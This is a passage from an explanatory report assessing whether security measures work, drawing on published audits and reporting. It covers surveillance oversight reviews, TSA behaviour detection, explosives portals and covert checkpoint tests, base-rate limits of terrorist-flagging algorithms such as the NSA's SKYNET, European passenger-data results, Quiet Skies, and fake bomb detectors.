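Reviews like these are rare. *Plots, murders, and money* (Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen, 2018), a companion to the study of intelligence officials described earlier, recorded every mention of effectiveness, cost and proportionality in about 150 public documents from the bodies that oversee the NSA, the CIA and GCHQ. Nearly all the documents date from 2006 to 2016.

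Only two of these bodies had evaluated whether a particular surveillance system worked, and both were American. One was the Oversight Board, which acted after Snowden's leaks, at the request of Congress and the president. The other was the Defense Department's inspector general, who audited the NSA's Trailblazer system because somebody had rung a hotline in 2002 to complain that the agency had passed over a cheaper and better one. The auditor largely agreed with the complaint. Trailblazer's cost eventually passed $1 billion. (Anderson does not count here because he was not part of a standing oversight body.)

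The other reviewers mostly assumed that the technology worked. The surveillance court found the phone-records programme lawful 35 times, and in its released opinions it considered the need for security but not whether the programme helped to meet that need. The Justice Department did give the court some evidence, saying that between May 2006 and the end of 2008 the FBI had opened 27 international terrorism investigations at least partly because of tips from the programme. That figure counts only investigations opened, and the Board later concluded that the programme had not changed the outcome of any that involved a threat to the United States.

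British commissioners reported on errors and on compliance with the law. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee watched spending, and congressional committees told the agencies to develop their own measures of effectiveness. Cayford and colleagues found no body that had considered effectiveness, cost and proportionality together. They compare this to the "impossible trinity" in economics, in which a country can achieve only two of three desirable policies at once. The comparison does not seem right, because although a programme may have to give up some privacy to gain effectiveness, a reviewer can still measure both, along with cost. Cayford and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, that lawmakers set up most of these bodies to watch one thing. The bodies depend on the agencies for documents, technical expertise and ideas about what counts as success.

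The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reviewed the FBI's use of Section 215 before the leak. In March 2008 it published its second review, which covered 2006, and for a later one it examined more than 10,000 documents. The reviews dealt with how the FBI used its orders and whether it had carried out earlier recommendations, but did not test what the NSA's database achieved.

Some checking of results also happened in secret. Until 2011 the NSA ran a parallel programme that collected records of Americans' emails in bulk. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2013 that they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that it worked. Officials could not supply any, and the programme closed that year. The public learned of this only after Snowden's leaks. A study of public documents will therefore miss some of the checking,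 and Cayford and colleagues note that the surveillance court may have dealt with effectiveness in opinions that remain secret. Still, every review that is now public began because a leaker, a hotline caller or the two senators pushed for it, not because an agency or its overseers had planned it from the start.

### Oversight since then

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which did the most thorough American reviews, lost most of its members in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democrats and left one Republican in office. The Board needs three members for a quorum and cannot issue a formal report without a quorum. Congress had renewed Section 702 in April 2024 for only two years, after the House split 212 to 212 on whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. The dismissals therefore came about 15 months before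 the programme was due to expire, when lawmakers would have had most use for a new review.

In Britain, Anderson had warned that his findings would "fade in time" like an old photograph. His one recommendation was a Technical Advisory Panel of independent, security-cleared experts to advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees the agencies' use of their powers. Parliament created the panel. Anderson's 2023 *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covered changes that the Home Office wanted. He endorsed lighter rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

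Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, based on an interview with the panel's chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, reported in 2025 that the panel had six members on contracts of 20 days a year, while the three agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion. The panel can legally require documents from the agencies but has never used that power, because it prefers to rely on trust. Three members are academics, and the others come from the defence industry or intelligence, at least two of them from GCHQ. Critics consider the panel too close to the agencies. Calder replies that members are there for their expertise and do not represent anyone, and that commissioners take their advice seriously.

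The agencies have not always earned that trust. In June 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had given the commissioner's office false information about a violent neo-Nazi informant, which led the office to rewrite a critical draft report. The office said MI5 had misled it. Inspectors could presumably also be misled about how much a database contributes to thousands of investigations.

Anderson proposed that the panel advise on changing technology and on ways to reduce intrusions on privacy. Finding out whether the powers work is not its main job. In April 2025 it published a guide to judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. Early on, its members hoped to measure intrusion scientifically, and they held a workshop with privacy groups and academics on how to do this. Calder had expected to be able to quantify intrusion, but she came to think that too much depends on context and now doubts that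 there will ever be such a measure.

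## What did audits of airport screening find?

Auditors check airport screening far more routinely than anyone checks surveillance. Between fiscal year 2003 and July 2015, GAO made 58 recommendations about the TSA's security technology, and the TSA carried out all but seven of them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog whose staff try to get weapons past checkpoints. Audit reports show what the TSA tested, when, and how it responded to bad results.

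### Watching for fear and deceit

The TSA called its behaviour-detection programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. Officers, usually in pairs, watched passengers at the checkpoint for signs of stress, fear or deception, such as how they swallowed or how wide their eyes were. They referred anyone who showed enough of these signs for extra screening, and called the police if more signs appeared or a document looked forged. GAO reported that the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT by November 2013.

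GAO's 2010 audit faulted the TSA for not validating the method before deploying it. The audit also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports with SPOT officers, on at least 23 occasions. This finding is weak evidence against the method, because GAO could not establish whether any officer had observed these people or whether they had behaved oddly.

The method works only if officers recognise the signs consistently and attackers show them more than other passengers do. GAO found in 2013 that some officers referred 26 passengers for every 160 hours they worked, while others referred none. To assess whether the signs mean anything, GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which pooled the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who judged by behaviour told lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent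 by chance. GAO also cited a 2008 finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, that there was no compelling evidence that observers in real operations could use signs of fear or nervousness in this way.

GAO advised the TSA to limit spending on the programme until it had scientific evidence. DHS (2013) rejected the advice and disputed GAO's reading of the research. The department had a point about the experiments, because volunteers in deception studies, often students, usually lose little if caught lying, whereas someone carrying a bomb has good reason to be afraid. But if the experiments don't apply to airports, they aren't evidence for or against the programme, and the TSA still needed evidence of its own.

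The department's best evidence was its 2011 study, in which officers picked out high-risk travellers about nine times as often as random selection did. But officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, and the study counted as high-risk anyone who had forged papers or a serious prohibited item, or whom police arrested. People with forged papers or an outstanding warrant have good reason to look nervous at a checkpoint, so finding them is little evidence that officers would notice a bomber.

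John Pistole, then head of the TSA, defended the officers on operational grounds instead. He told a House hearing in November 2013 that without them more passengers would face pat-downs and queues would get longer, which may well have been true.

Although the department had rejected GAO's 2013 recommendation, it cut 471 of the programme's 3,131 posts, which saved about $35.4 million a year. Officials told GAO that the recommendation was one of several reasons for the cut. The TSA also revised its list of signs and hired a contractor to search for research that supported them. In July 2017 GAO found that 175 of the 178 sources the TSA cited gave no valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites.

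In October 2016 the TSA began covertly testing whether officers could spot certain signs, but the test covered only four airports, and as of August 2017 the agency had no plans to extend it. Good results would have shown that officers can recognise the signs, but not whether attackers display them.

The separate programme ended that year. Queues contributed to its end as well as evidence, because in 2016 Congress had ordered the TSA to use the behaviour officers for ordinary screening, particularly to keep its expedited lanes open.

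### The puffer portals

Engineers could easily test the TSA's explosives trace portals, which passengers called puffers. A passenger stood in a booth while jets of air blew particles off their skin and clothes, and a sensor checked the air for traces of explosives. After suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners in August 2004, the TSA wanted a machine that could find a bomb under clothing, which a metal detector can miss.

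Tests in 2004 and 2005 suggested that earlier portal models did not work reliably in airports. According to GAO's October 2009 report on checkpoint technology, TSA officials knew this when they began installing portals in January 2006, and they had not tested the models they were buying in realistic conditions. They told GAO that they had wanted to respond quickly to the threat of suicide bombers. They halted the rollout in June 2006, after sending 101 portals to 36 airports, because the machines performed badly and were hard to install and maintain. Dust and humidity in the terminals contributed to these problems. The TSA had bought 207 portals for about $30 million, and it withdrew the ones in use over the next few years.

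This is the closest that airport screening comes to the pattern critics describe, since officials knew about the doubts and gave the threat as their reason for going ahead. The Russian bombings had shown a real gap, and a machine that worked some of the time might have been better than none. But officials could have put portals in a handful of airports first and bought the rest only once they worked.

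The TSA gave up on the portals within about six months of installing the first, but kept behaviour detection for a decade, probably because the portals' failures were easier to see. Screeners and passengers could tell when a machine was out of order, but an officer who misses a terrorist sees only what looks like an ordinary passenger.

The TSA did not fully change its practices after the portals. GAO later testified that the agency had not consistently evaluated the overall effectiveness of new technologies before adopting them. In March 2014, GAO told the TSA to start collecting airport data on secondary screening, when an officer checks a passenger by hand after a body scanner raises an alarm. An object that a scanner detects may still get through if the officer fails to find it.

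### Sixty-seven misses in seventy tries

Covert tests assess the machine and the officer together. On 1 June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results showing that undercover testers from Homeland Security had got fake explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head the same day.

In November 2015, Inspector General John Roth gave Congress no figures because the department had classified the results as Secret, but he described the tests (DHS OIG, 2015). Auditors with no special knowledge or training tested screening at eight airports of different sizes. The results were consistent across all eight, and the auditors attributed the failures to equipment, procedures and human error.

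If the leaked figure is right, screeners caught three items in 70 attempts, or about 4 per cent. The sample is small, but it makes a true catch rate above about 12 per cent unlikely. The test is therefore good evidence that, on ordinary days, these checkpoints would have missed most items of the kind the auditors carried, hidden in the same way.

The result would have been different with other items or hiding places. TSA officers find thousands of guns in carry-on bags every year, mostly because the owners forgot about them and hadn't tried to hide them, so a test using guns left loose in bags would presumably have gone much better. The test also didn't measure false positives, which matter because officers who searched every passenger thoroughly would catch nearly everything but bring the airport to a halt. It also couldn't show whether the police or a watch list would have stopped a real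 attacker earlier.

Results also depend on who does the testing. In fiscal year 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat its own covert tests at 40 airports. Officers did worse on the contractor's tests than on those run by local TSA staff at the same airports, so GAO judged the agency's official pass rates unreliable and probably too high. Local staff may have made the tests easier, or officers may have heard about them beforehand, but GAO did not establish the cause. In the same year, an average of nearly 95 per cent of officers passed every part of their annual proficiency review at the first attempt. The review tests whether officers can search a bag properly when they know they are being assessed, and gives little evidence of how well they search after many bags on a normal shift.

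After the leak, the TSA retrained its officers. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in November 2015, the agency's new head, Peter Neffenger, blamed the failures partly on too much attention to speed. In April 2016 the TSA began sending testers from headquarters as a check on local testers, and by 2017 it was running about 4,000 headquarters tests and 8,000 local tests a year.

In 2017 the inspector general tested the checkpoints again, and a source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80 per cent, according to International Airport Review. The public does not know how many attempts the testers made or whether they used items similar to those in the earlier test, so it cannot tell how much of the drop from 96 per cent reflects better screening.

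### Which measures had data

GAO's 2017 report compared six security measures by asking the TSA what evidence it had that each one detected or disrupted threats. The costs in the table are direct costs to the TSA in fiscal year 2015.

| Measure | Cost | Evidence the TSA had | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking passengers against watch lists | $99 million | Share of records checked, and number of high-risk passengers identified | No count of listed people whom the system missed |
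| Checkpoint screening | $2,294 million | Covert tests, and fake threat images in X-ray pictures | Unreliable covert tests, and image scores missing for some airports |
| Checked-baggage screening | $1,332 million | Covert tests | No independent tests to compare them with |
| Explosives-detection dogs | $119 million | Annual certification and covert tests | Duplicate entries, errors and possibly missing results |
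| Behaviour detection | $189 million | None | |
| Air marshals | $801 million | None | |

The two measures without data cost $990 million, about a fifth of the total. Some of the evidence for the other four was weak. For watch lists, the TSA reported that it had checked 100 per cent of more than 816 million passenger records. This shows that the system was running, but a system that checked every record and failed to match misspelt names would also score 100 per cent.

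The best explanation for why the TSA had data on only some of the six measures is that testers can plant a target for some and not for others. They can hide a fake bomb in a suitcase or put one in front of a dog, but they can't reproduce the state of mind of someone about to carry out a suicide attack or stage a hijacking on a scheduled flight. A staged hijacking also wouldn't measure deterrence, which officials say is largely why air marshals matter. Security framing alone can't explain the difference in data, since all six are security measures. Money doesn't explain it either, since air marshals cost about eight times as much as the watch-list checks.

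But this only partly excuses the TSA. The department's 2011 comparison with random selection was the right kind of experiment for behaviour detection, and the department could have repeated it without telling officers which passengers had been selected at random. For air marshals, outside researchers had already published the break-even analysis described earlier. The portals were easy to test, and the TSA tested them but bought them despite the results.

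Missing data also affected later decisions. In 2014 the TSA built a computer model to compare combinations of measures, such as a checkpoint with dogs and one without. Where data were missing, as with behaviour detection, its analysts used expert judgement. The model covered explosives but not guns, and left out air marshals and cockpit doors. The analysts prepared cost figures but stopped comparing costs because they believed other offices could do it. Officials said the model contributed to their decision to send 146 more body scanners to airports that had none.

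GAO asked the TSA to compare the cost and effectiveness of all its measures, and the TSA agreed. By June 2020, TSA officials had expanded their analysis from technology alone to 34 kinds of capability and had begun including cost, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

### The case for layers

The TSA's main answer to such findings is that no single measure has to be good enough by itself. Under its "layers of security" approach, it uses a mix of measures at each airport, varies the mix with the risk, and adds to it after new plots, as it did when police broke up a plan to use liquid explosives in 2006. An attacker has to get past all of the measures, and may be deterred by having to do so. Officials also told GAO that the system changes constantly to meet new threats, which makes it hard to assess as a whole.

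The argument is sound in principle. Suppose each of five layers independently catches 30 per cent of attackers. Each layer looks poor, but an attacker has only a 17 per cent chance of getting past all five (0.7^5). If one layer actually catches only 4 per cent, the attacker's chance rises to 23 per cent, and that layer adds almost nothing for its cost. So an agency that relies on layers needs to know how good each one is. Otherwise, officials can excuse any weak layer by pointing to the others.

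Roth told Congress that his testers had also found layers of security missing at checkpoints. Some airport workers don't go through checkpoints the way passengers do, and Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reported that the TSA had failed to enforce its own staff-vetting rules at about 20 airports.

Rahmanan (2026) reports in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* that Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who coined "security theater", gives most of the credit to cockpit doors and passengers who are readier to respond. His explanation is persuasive for hijackings, but a cockpit door does not stop a bomb in the cabin, which is the threat body scanners and baggage machines are meant to address.

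### Shoes, scanners and a secret finding

The most recent dispute is over the government's decision to stop making most passengers take off their shoes at checkpoints. They had had to do so for years because a man tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on a flight to the United States in December 2001. Travellers the TSA had approved as low-risk could already keep their shoes on, and on 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, let nearly everyone else do the same. The department said this would cut waiting times, and that new technology and its "multi-layered security approach" would maintain standards.

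The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, was running covert tests at the time. On 26 August he sent Noem a Seven-Day Letter, a rarely used warning about an urgent problem, according to a statement by Senator Tammy Duckworth published by RiverBender, a local news site. His testers had reportedly found that certain body scanners could not scan shoes.

CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes letters about what happened next. On 18 September the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, including three members of Congress and seven department employees but not the leaders of the TSA, who would have had to fix the problem. Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November. The law gave the department 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do, but it did not reply. Cuffari's office wrote in December, February and March, and asked Noem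 to lift the restriction. Noem had told lawmakers under oath that the department had already carried out all the recommendations. Cuffari wrote in March 2026 that he had received no written or oral evidence of this.

In April, Duckworth asked the TSA to bring back the shoes-off rule at once (CBS News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*). The agencies called the reporting misleading and said they had run more than 1,000 covert tests (IBTimes UK, *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*). A thousand tests would be enough to settle the question, but the count means little without the results. In November 2026, Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that the change had never put anyone at risk, after a congressman had called a classified briefing "very concerning" (Price 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after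 congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*).

Nobody outside the government can tell who is right about the scanners. Keeping the details from the public was reasonable, but that does not explain why the department withheld the finding from the TSA. The evaluation took place and, as far as the letters show, was competent, but the department's secrecy kept it from the people who could act on it. The department had dropped a precaution for convenience, rather than using a threat to protect an unproven device, but secrecy shielded that decision just as effectively.

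Secrecy has also limited what the public can learn about the TSA's newer cameras, which compare passengers' faces with their identity documents. The inspector general has published a summary of an audit of the cameras, and *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) describes the inspector general's criticism of how the agency protects the data. The part of the audit that would show whether the system works is classified, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026).

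## How well do algorithms pick out terrorists among travellers and phone users?

Airport checkpoints screen every passenger with much the same machines. Security agencies also use software to search bookings or phone records for people who resemble terrorists, so they can decide whom to examine more closely. Because terrorists are so rare, it is hard to prove that scanners prevent attacks, and most of the people the software flags are not terrorists.

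### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency searches 50 million people, 500 of whom are real targets. The base rate, or share of real targets in the group, is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that its software is better than any agency is likely to have, catching 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 450 targets and about 50,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

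The agency could truthfully call this software 99.9 per cent accurate, because it is right about that share of the population. But a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999 per cent.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of targets the software catches and f the share of innocent people it flags, the share of flags that are correct is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, f matters far more than s. Catching every target would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent. For half the flags to be correct, the software could flag at most about one innocent person in 110,000.

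A flag can still be useful. In the example, a flagged person is about 900 times more likely to be a target than someone picked at random. Whether that helps depends on what the agency does next. If a clerk spends two minutes comparing each flagged booking with a police file, checking the whole list takes about 1,700 hours, or one person's working year. If two officers follow each flagged person for a day, the work takes about 460 officers all year. More intrusive follow-up also does more harm to innocent people, most of whom would never notice the clerk's check.

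Starting from a narrower group helps even more. Among 10,000 people who have been in touch with a known terrorist cell, 100 might be targets. The same software would flag 90 of them and about 10 innocent people, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. The NSA's phone-record searches, which had to begin with a number linked to terrorism, relied on the same idea.

An agency can also run a second test on everyone the first one flags. With the same error rates, the second test would leave 405 targets and about 50 innocent people, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If one program flags a passenger for unusual travel, another program that reads the same bookings will probably flag them too.

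The arithmetic applies to any search for a few people in a large crowd, including the face recognition that immigration officers now use. It also assumes that somebody knows the error rates, which is rarely true in counterterrorism.

### Why fraud detection is a poor model

Data mining means searching large sets of records for telling patterns. Officials who wanted to use it to find terrorists could point to banks, which use similar software to spot stolen credit cards. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a study by a panel of the US National Academies, examined that comparison and concluded that data mining had helped companies find consumer fraud but was less helpful against terrorism, because so little is known about which patterns indicate terrorist activity.

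Card companies can learn from huge numbers of confirmed frauds. They usually find out soon whether a flag was right, because the customer confirms or disowns the purchase, and a mistake takes only a phone call to resolve. Terrorist plots are few and differ from one another, and an agency may never learn whether someone it flagged and then left alone was dangerous. So an agency that copied a card company's software would probably have a worse catch rate and more false flags than the company does, and it would have much more trouble measuring either.

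The panel was equally doubtful about watching people's behaviour for signs of terrorist intent. It found no scientific consensus that such methods were ready for operational use in counterterrorism. The TSA had begun posting behaviour-detection officers about a year earlier.

The study's main proposal was a framework for judging programmes that collect or mine personal data. Its criteria for effectiveness include the programme's purpose, the reasons to expect it to work and the experiments that support it. The framework also covers whether the programme is lawful and how it affects privacy. According to the news release, which beSpacific's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* reproduces, agencies should be required to evaluate programmes this way before they start and regularly while they run, whether or not they are classified.

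Nextgov's *Data tools outstrip laws, policies* (2008) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which runs several such programmes, co-sponsored the study with the National Science Foundation, but that the government did not review the text before publication. The panel looked only at unclassified programmes and made no recommendation about any particular one, though it said its findings applied to classified programmes too. That was an inference, and a secret programme might in principle have had better data, though one that later leaked did not.

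### Seven couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET*, a set of slides that Edward Snowden leaked, describes an NSA attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers from the phone records of people in Pakistan. The analysts reasoned that couriers use their phones in unusual ways. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the signs could include where a phone went, frequent changes of handset, and receiving calls without making any.

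The analysts had the phones of seven known couriers. For comparison, they drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target, which is reasonable when targets are rare. They trained a random forest on the phones of six couriers and tested whether it could find the seventh, repeating this with each courier left out in turn. A random forest is a program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones.

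The NSA's wider test covered 55 million phones, so a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent would mean about 99,000 phones wrongly flagged. If 1,000 of the phones had belonged to couriers, a number chosen only for illustration, the program would have found 500 of them, and about 1 flag in 200 would have been correct.

The analysts then looked for more examples. The ACLU's *SKYNET*, a copy of the same slides, shows that they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers and kept the mobiles with "interesting" travel patterns. With these examples, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 phones out of 55 million. On the same illustrative assumption, about one flag in ten would be right, which is respectable for a list that analysts go on to check. But the analysts had chosen the extra phones partly because the travel patterns already looked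 suspicious, so the program was learning the analysts' idea of a courier as well as how couriers behave.

The catch rate is also very uncertain, because finding three or four of seven couriers is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent.

For the 55 million phones, the analysts had no list of couriers to check against, so they counted how many of the top-ranked phones the NSA was already targeting. The program trained on the seven couriers alone ranked one such phone in its top 100, compared with 0.13 expected by chance. The slides call this a sevenfold improvement over random performance, but it rests on a single phone. The top 500 included five, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, which is slightly better evidence. These matches show some agreement between the program's rankings and the analysts' suspicions, but not whether the suspicions were right or whether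 the other 495 phones belonged to undiscovered couriers or uninvolved people.

In one slide's example, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A US database listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militants may well travel and use a phone much as a courier does.

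Patrick Ball, the director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told reporters that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the program, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was worthless. The second criticism can apply at most to the ordinary phones, because the slides show that the analysts left each courier out of the training data when they tested for him.

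His other objections are stronger. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, Ball called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate. The NSA had already identified the seven couriers. Couriers it had missed may have behaved differently, so leaving out one known courier at a time can't measure how well the program would find them.

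The slides do not show whether or how the NSA used the output. Some press reports suggested that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people through drone strikes, but Ball doubted this. A list that was mostly wrong could still have saved analysts work if they only read through the top few hundred numbers, but it would have been indefensible as the sole basis for a strike.

### Passenger data in Europe

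European police search airline bookings on a much larger scale, and they publish some of the results. Since 2016, an EU law has required airlines to send booking details (passenger name records) to a police office in each country. The office checks them against police databases of wanted people and missing objects, and can also check them for patterns, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose. Only the pattern search looks for people the police don't already know about.

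By spring 2019, Germany's system for screening air passengers had processed about 1.2 million people and produced 94,098 automatic hits, roughly one for every 13 passengers. Officials checked the hits by hand and confirmed 277. In reply to a parliamentary question, ministers said in *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (2019) that the software was not at fault. They explained that airlines mostly did not supply dates of birth, so the system could not tell a wanted person from a traveller with the same name.

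The reply also shows that the pattern search did not exist yet. Critics can fairly cite the 277 as evidence of poor data, but it does not measure whether an algorithm can recognise an unknown terrorist.

Officials have since confirmed a much larger share of hits. The figures for 2019 to 2021 come from *EU PNR directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers* (2022), and those for 2022 come from a Bundestag document. The later figures come from two more replies to parliament by the German government, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

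| Period | Automatic hits | Confirmed by officials | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months, to spring 2019 | 94,098 | 277 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | | | about 2% |
| 2020 | | | about 7% |
| 2021 | | | about 12% |
| 2022 | 441,608 | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2024 | 214,240 | 89,982 | 42% |
| 2025 | 247,042 | 100,406 | 41% |

For 2024 and 2025 the government counted several hits on the same passenger and flight as one case, which may explain part of the rise. Still, a system in which two in five hits survive a manual check performs much better than the one that became notorious. The manual check also takes little staff time. About 100 staff at the federal police office handled the 2025 cases, about 11 each per working day.

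"Confirmed" means only that the passenger or document really was the one in the database. In 2025, 76,204 of the alerts that the office passed on concerned objects, presumably largely passports and identity cards reported lost or stolen, and the government had not analysed what happened as a result. In *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel*, the civil liberties group Statewatch took the equivalent figure for 2024 to mean that police had searched 67,000 people and taken no further action, but the German reply doesn't support that. Alerts about people led police to arrest 1,556 passengers in 2025, about one for every 114,000 passenger journeys. The government has no finer breakdown of the alerts, so nobody outside it can tell how many of the arrests had anything to do with terrorism.

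Border guards might have caught some of these people anyway, because they check travellers arriving from outside the EU against the same databases. Passenger data probably add most on flights within Europe, where there is often no passport control. In 2024, 616 of the 1,525 arrests involved flights inside the EU. This is the most useful figure in the German replies for judging what the system contributes, but the government said it did not record the figure for 2025.

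The pattern search, the part closest to the popular idea of an algorithm that looks for terrorists, is now running. In October 2025 the office had 83 patterns in use, 53 of them for the federal police, 27 for customs and three for the criminal police. The customs patterns presumably look for smugglers more than for terrorists. The patterns produced 4,615 cases in 2025 from 177 million passenger journeys, so they must be fairly narrow. But the government did not report how many of those cases officials confirmed, or what police found when they stopped the passengers.

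The EU's own evaluation also doesn't show whether the systems flagged the right passengers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) reports that automated processing flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019 and that police offices passed on 0.11 per cent after checking. Officials took these small percentages as a sign that the systems were well targeted, but the percentages would be the same if the systems had picked out the wrong people.

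The Commission judged effectiveness from member states' reports and case studies. Some of the cases are impressive. In one, the pattern search singled out a traveller who might have been heading for a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that he belonged to a violent extremist organisation. But like the 60 cases in Anderson's review, these don't show how often the tool succeeds, and the Commission gave no count of the tool's failures.

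The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wrote to the Commission that 13 case studies without their detailed circumstances could not show that the law was necessary. It noted that in one of the successes, the ordinary border check would have identified the fugitive, who was arrested as he landed from outside the EU, so the passenger data had only given police extra time. It also calculated from the percentages that if the law covered 924 million passengers a year, 5.5 million would be flagged and officials would clear 4.4 million of them. The passenger total is probably somewhat too high, because the law did not cover every flight, but the regulators were right that a small share of so many passengers is a lot of people.

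Some offices could not have supplied better evidence. In a reply published by the Austrian Parliament, the government said that its passenger-data office did not process the results of investigations, so successes were not apparent unless the hits themselves were counted as successes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the law in 2022, provided that countries interpret it strictly. The European Commission says on its web page *Passenger name record (PNR)* that a further evaluation is under way, and Statewatch reported that it was due in the summer of 2026.

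### Quiet Skies

The American counterpart, Quiet Skies, assigned far more expensive staff to the passengers it flagged. The TSA set it up in 2012 to give extra screening to passengers who weren't on a watch list but might pose a higher risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. Analysts wrote rules based on intelligence about how terrorists travel, and software applied them to passengers' travel records.

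In March 2018 the TSA added surveillance by armed air marshals, who watched flagged passengers in the airport and on the plane, as HSToday reported. The public learned of this from the press that July. The marshals used a checklist that, according to The Points Guy's *TSA Quiet Skies under fire*, included whether the passenger went to the bathroom, touched their face or stared, and whether their Adam's apple jumped. GAO had found in 2013 and again in 2017 that much the same kinds of signs had little scientific support, so the marshals had no reliable way of clearing an innocent passenger flagged by a rule.

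In 2019 GAO reported that the TSA had no comprehensive measure of how well the rules worked. Officials replied that this was difficult to measure. Techdirt's *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless* harshly criticized this reply and pointed out that the marshals had trailed some 5,000 people without stopping a single terrorist.

The officials had a point about outcomes, though. Suppose one American air traveller in ten million is planning an attack, and the rules make a flagged passenger 900 times as likely as the average traveller to be planning one, as in the example of the 50 million. Among 5,000 flagged passengers, the marshals should expect to find 0.45 attackers, so even with rules this good they would most likely have found none.

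But the TSA could have compared flagged passengers with randomly chosen ones, as in the 2011 study of behaviour detection, but without telling officers which were which. It could also have run the equivalent of a covert checkpoint test by feeding the software invented bookings modelled on how past plotters had travelled and counting how many it flagged.

In November 2020 the department's inspector general reported that the TSA had not properly planned, implemented or managed Quiet Skies. The TSA had set no performance goals or measures that could show whether the programme was effective, did not always follow its own guidance, and had no central office to ensure staff handled passenger data properly. In fiscal years 2015 to 2019 the programme led to one passenger being denied travel. By the time of the report it had been running for eight years, although the TSA's parent department had co-sponsored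 the 2008 study, which advised evaluating such programmes before they begin.

Quiet Skies ran for more than four years after that. On 5 June 2025, Noem announced that she was closing it. The department said that the programme cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack. It also accused the Biden administration of using the programme against political opponents while exempting well-connected friends. Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who had become President Trump's director of national intelligence, had said in 2024 that air marshals were following her.

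The announcement therefore mixed a claim about effectiveness with a charge of abuse, and it is hard to know which one led to the closure. The claim about effectiveness was also the weakest available, since air marshals on ordinary flights have no record of stopping an attack either, and the department kept them. The inspector general had given the department a better reason in 2020, when it found that after eight years the TSA still had no way to tell whether the rules worked.

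## How did fake bomb detectors and other failed devices get bought?

A hand-held bomb detector is far easier to test than a programme like Quiet Skies. A tester hides explosives, an operator searches for them, and within a day the tester knows how often the operator was right. Yet in the 2000s, armies and police forces in Iraq, Thailand, Mexico and other countries spent tens of millions of dollars on two British detectors that had no working parts.

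James McCormick's company, ATSC, sold the ADE 651, and Gary Bolton's company, Global Technical, sold the GT200. Each was a plastic handle with an antenna on a loose hinge. The operator inserted a card for the target substance, walked about to generate the static electricity that supposedly powered the device, and waited for the antenna to swing towards the target. Brochures for the GT200 advertised detection at hundreds of metres and through lead-lined walls. In January 2010 BBC journalists opened one and found an empty case. The antenna swung because operators tilted their wrists slightly without noticing.

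McCormick sold more than 7,000 devices for $2,500 to $30,000 each, according to Richard Hone, the judge who sentenced him, in *R v James McCormick* (2013). Each cost under $50 to make, and McCormick had copied the design from a gadget for finding lost golf balls. One invoice listed more than $38 million of sales to Iraq over nearly three years. The Thai army alone bought 757 GT200s, most of them to fight an insurgency in the south, and Reuters' *THAILAND* put the price at $27,000 to $36,000 each. Mexican agencies bought more than 940 GT200s, most of them for the army, at roughly $22,000 to $45,000 each.

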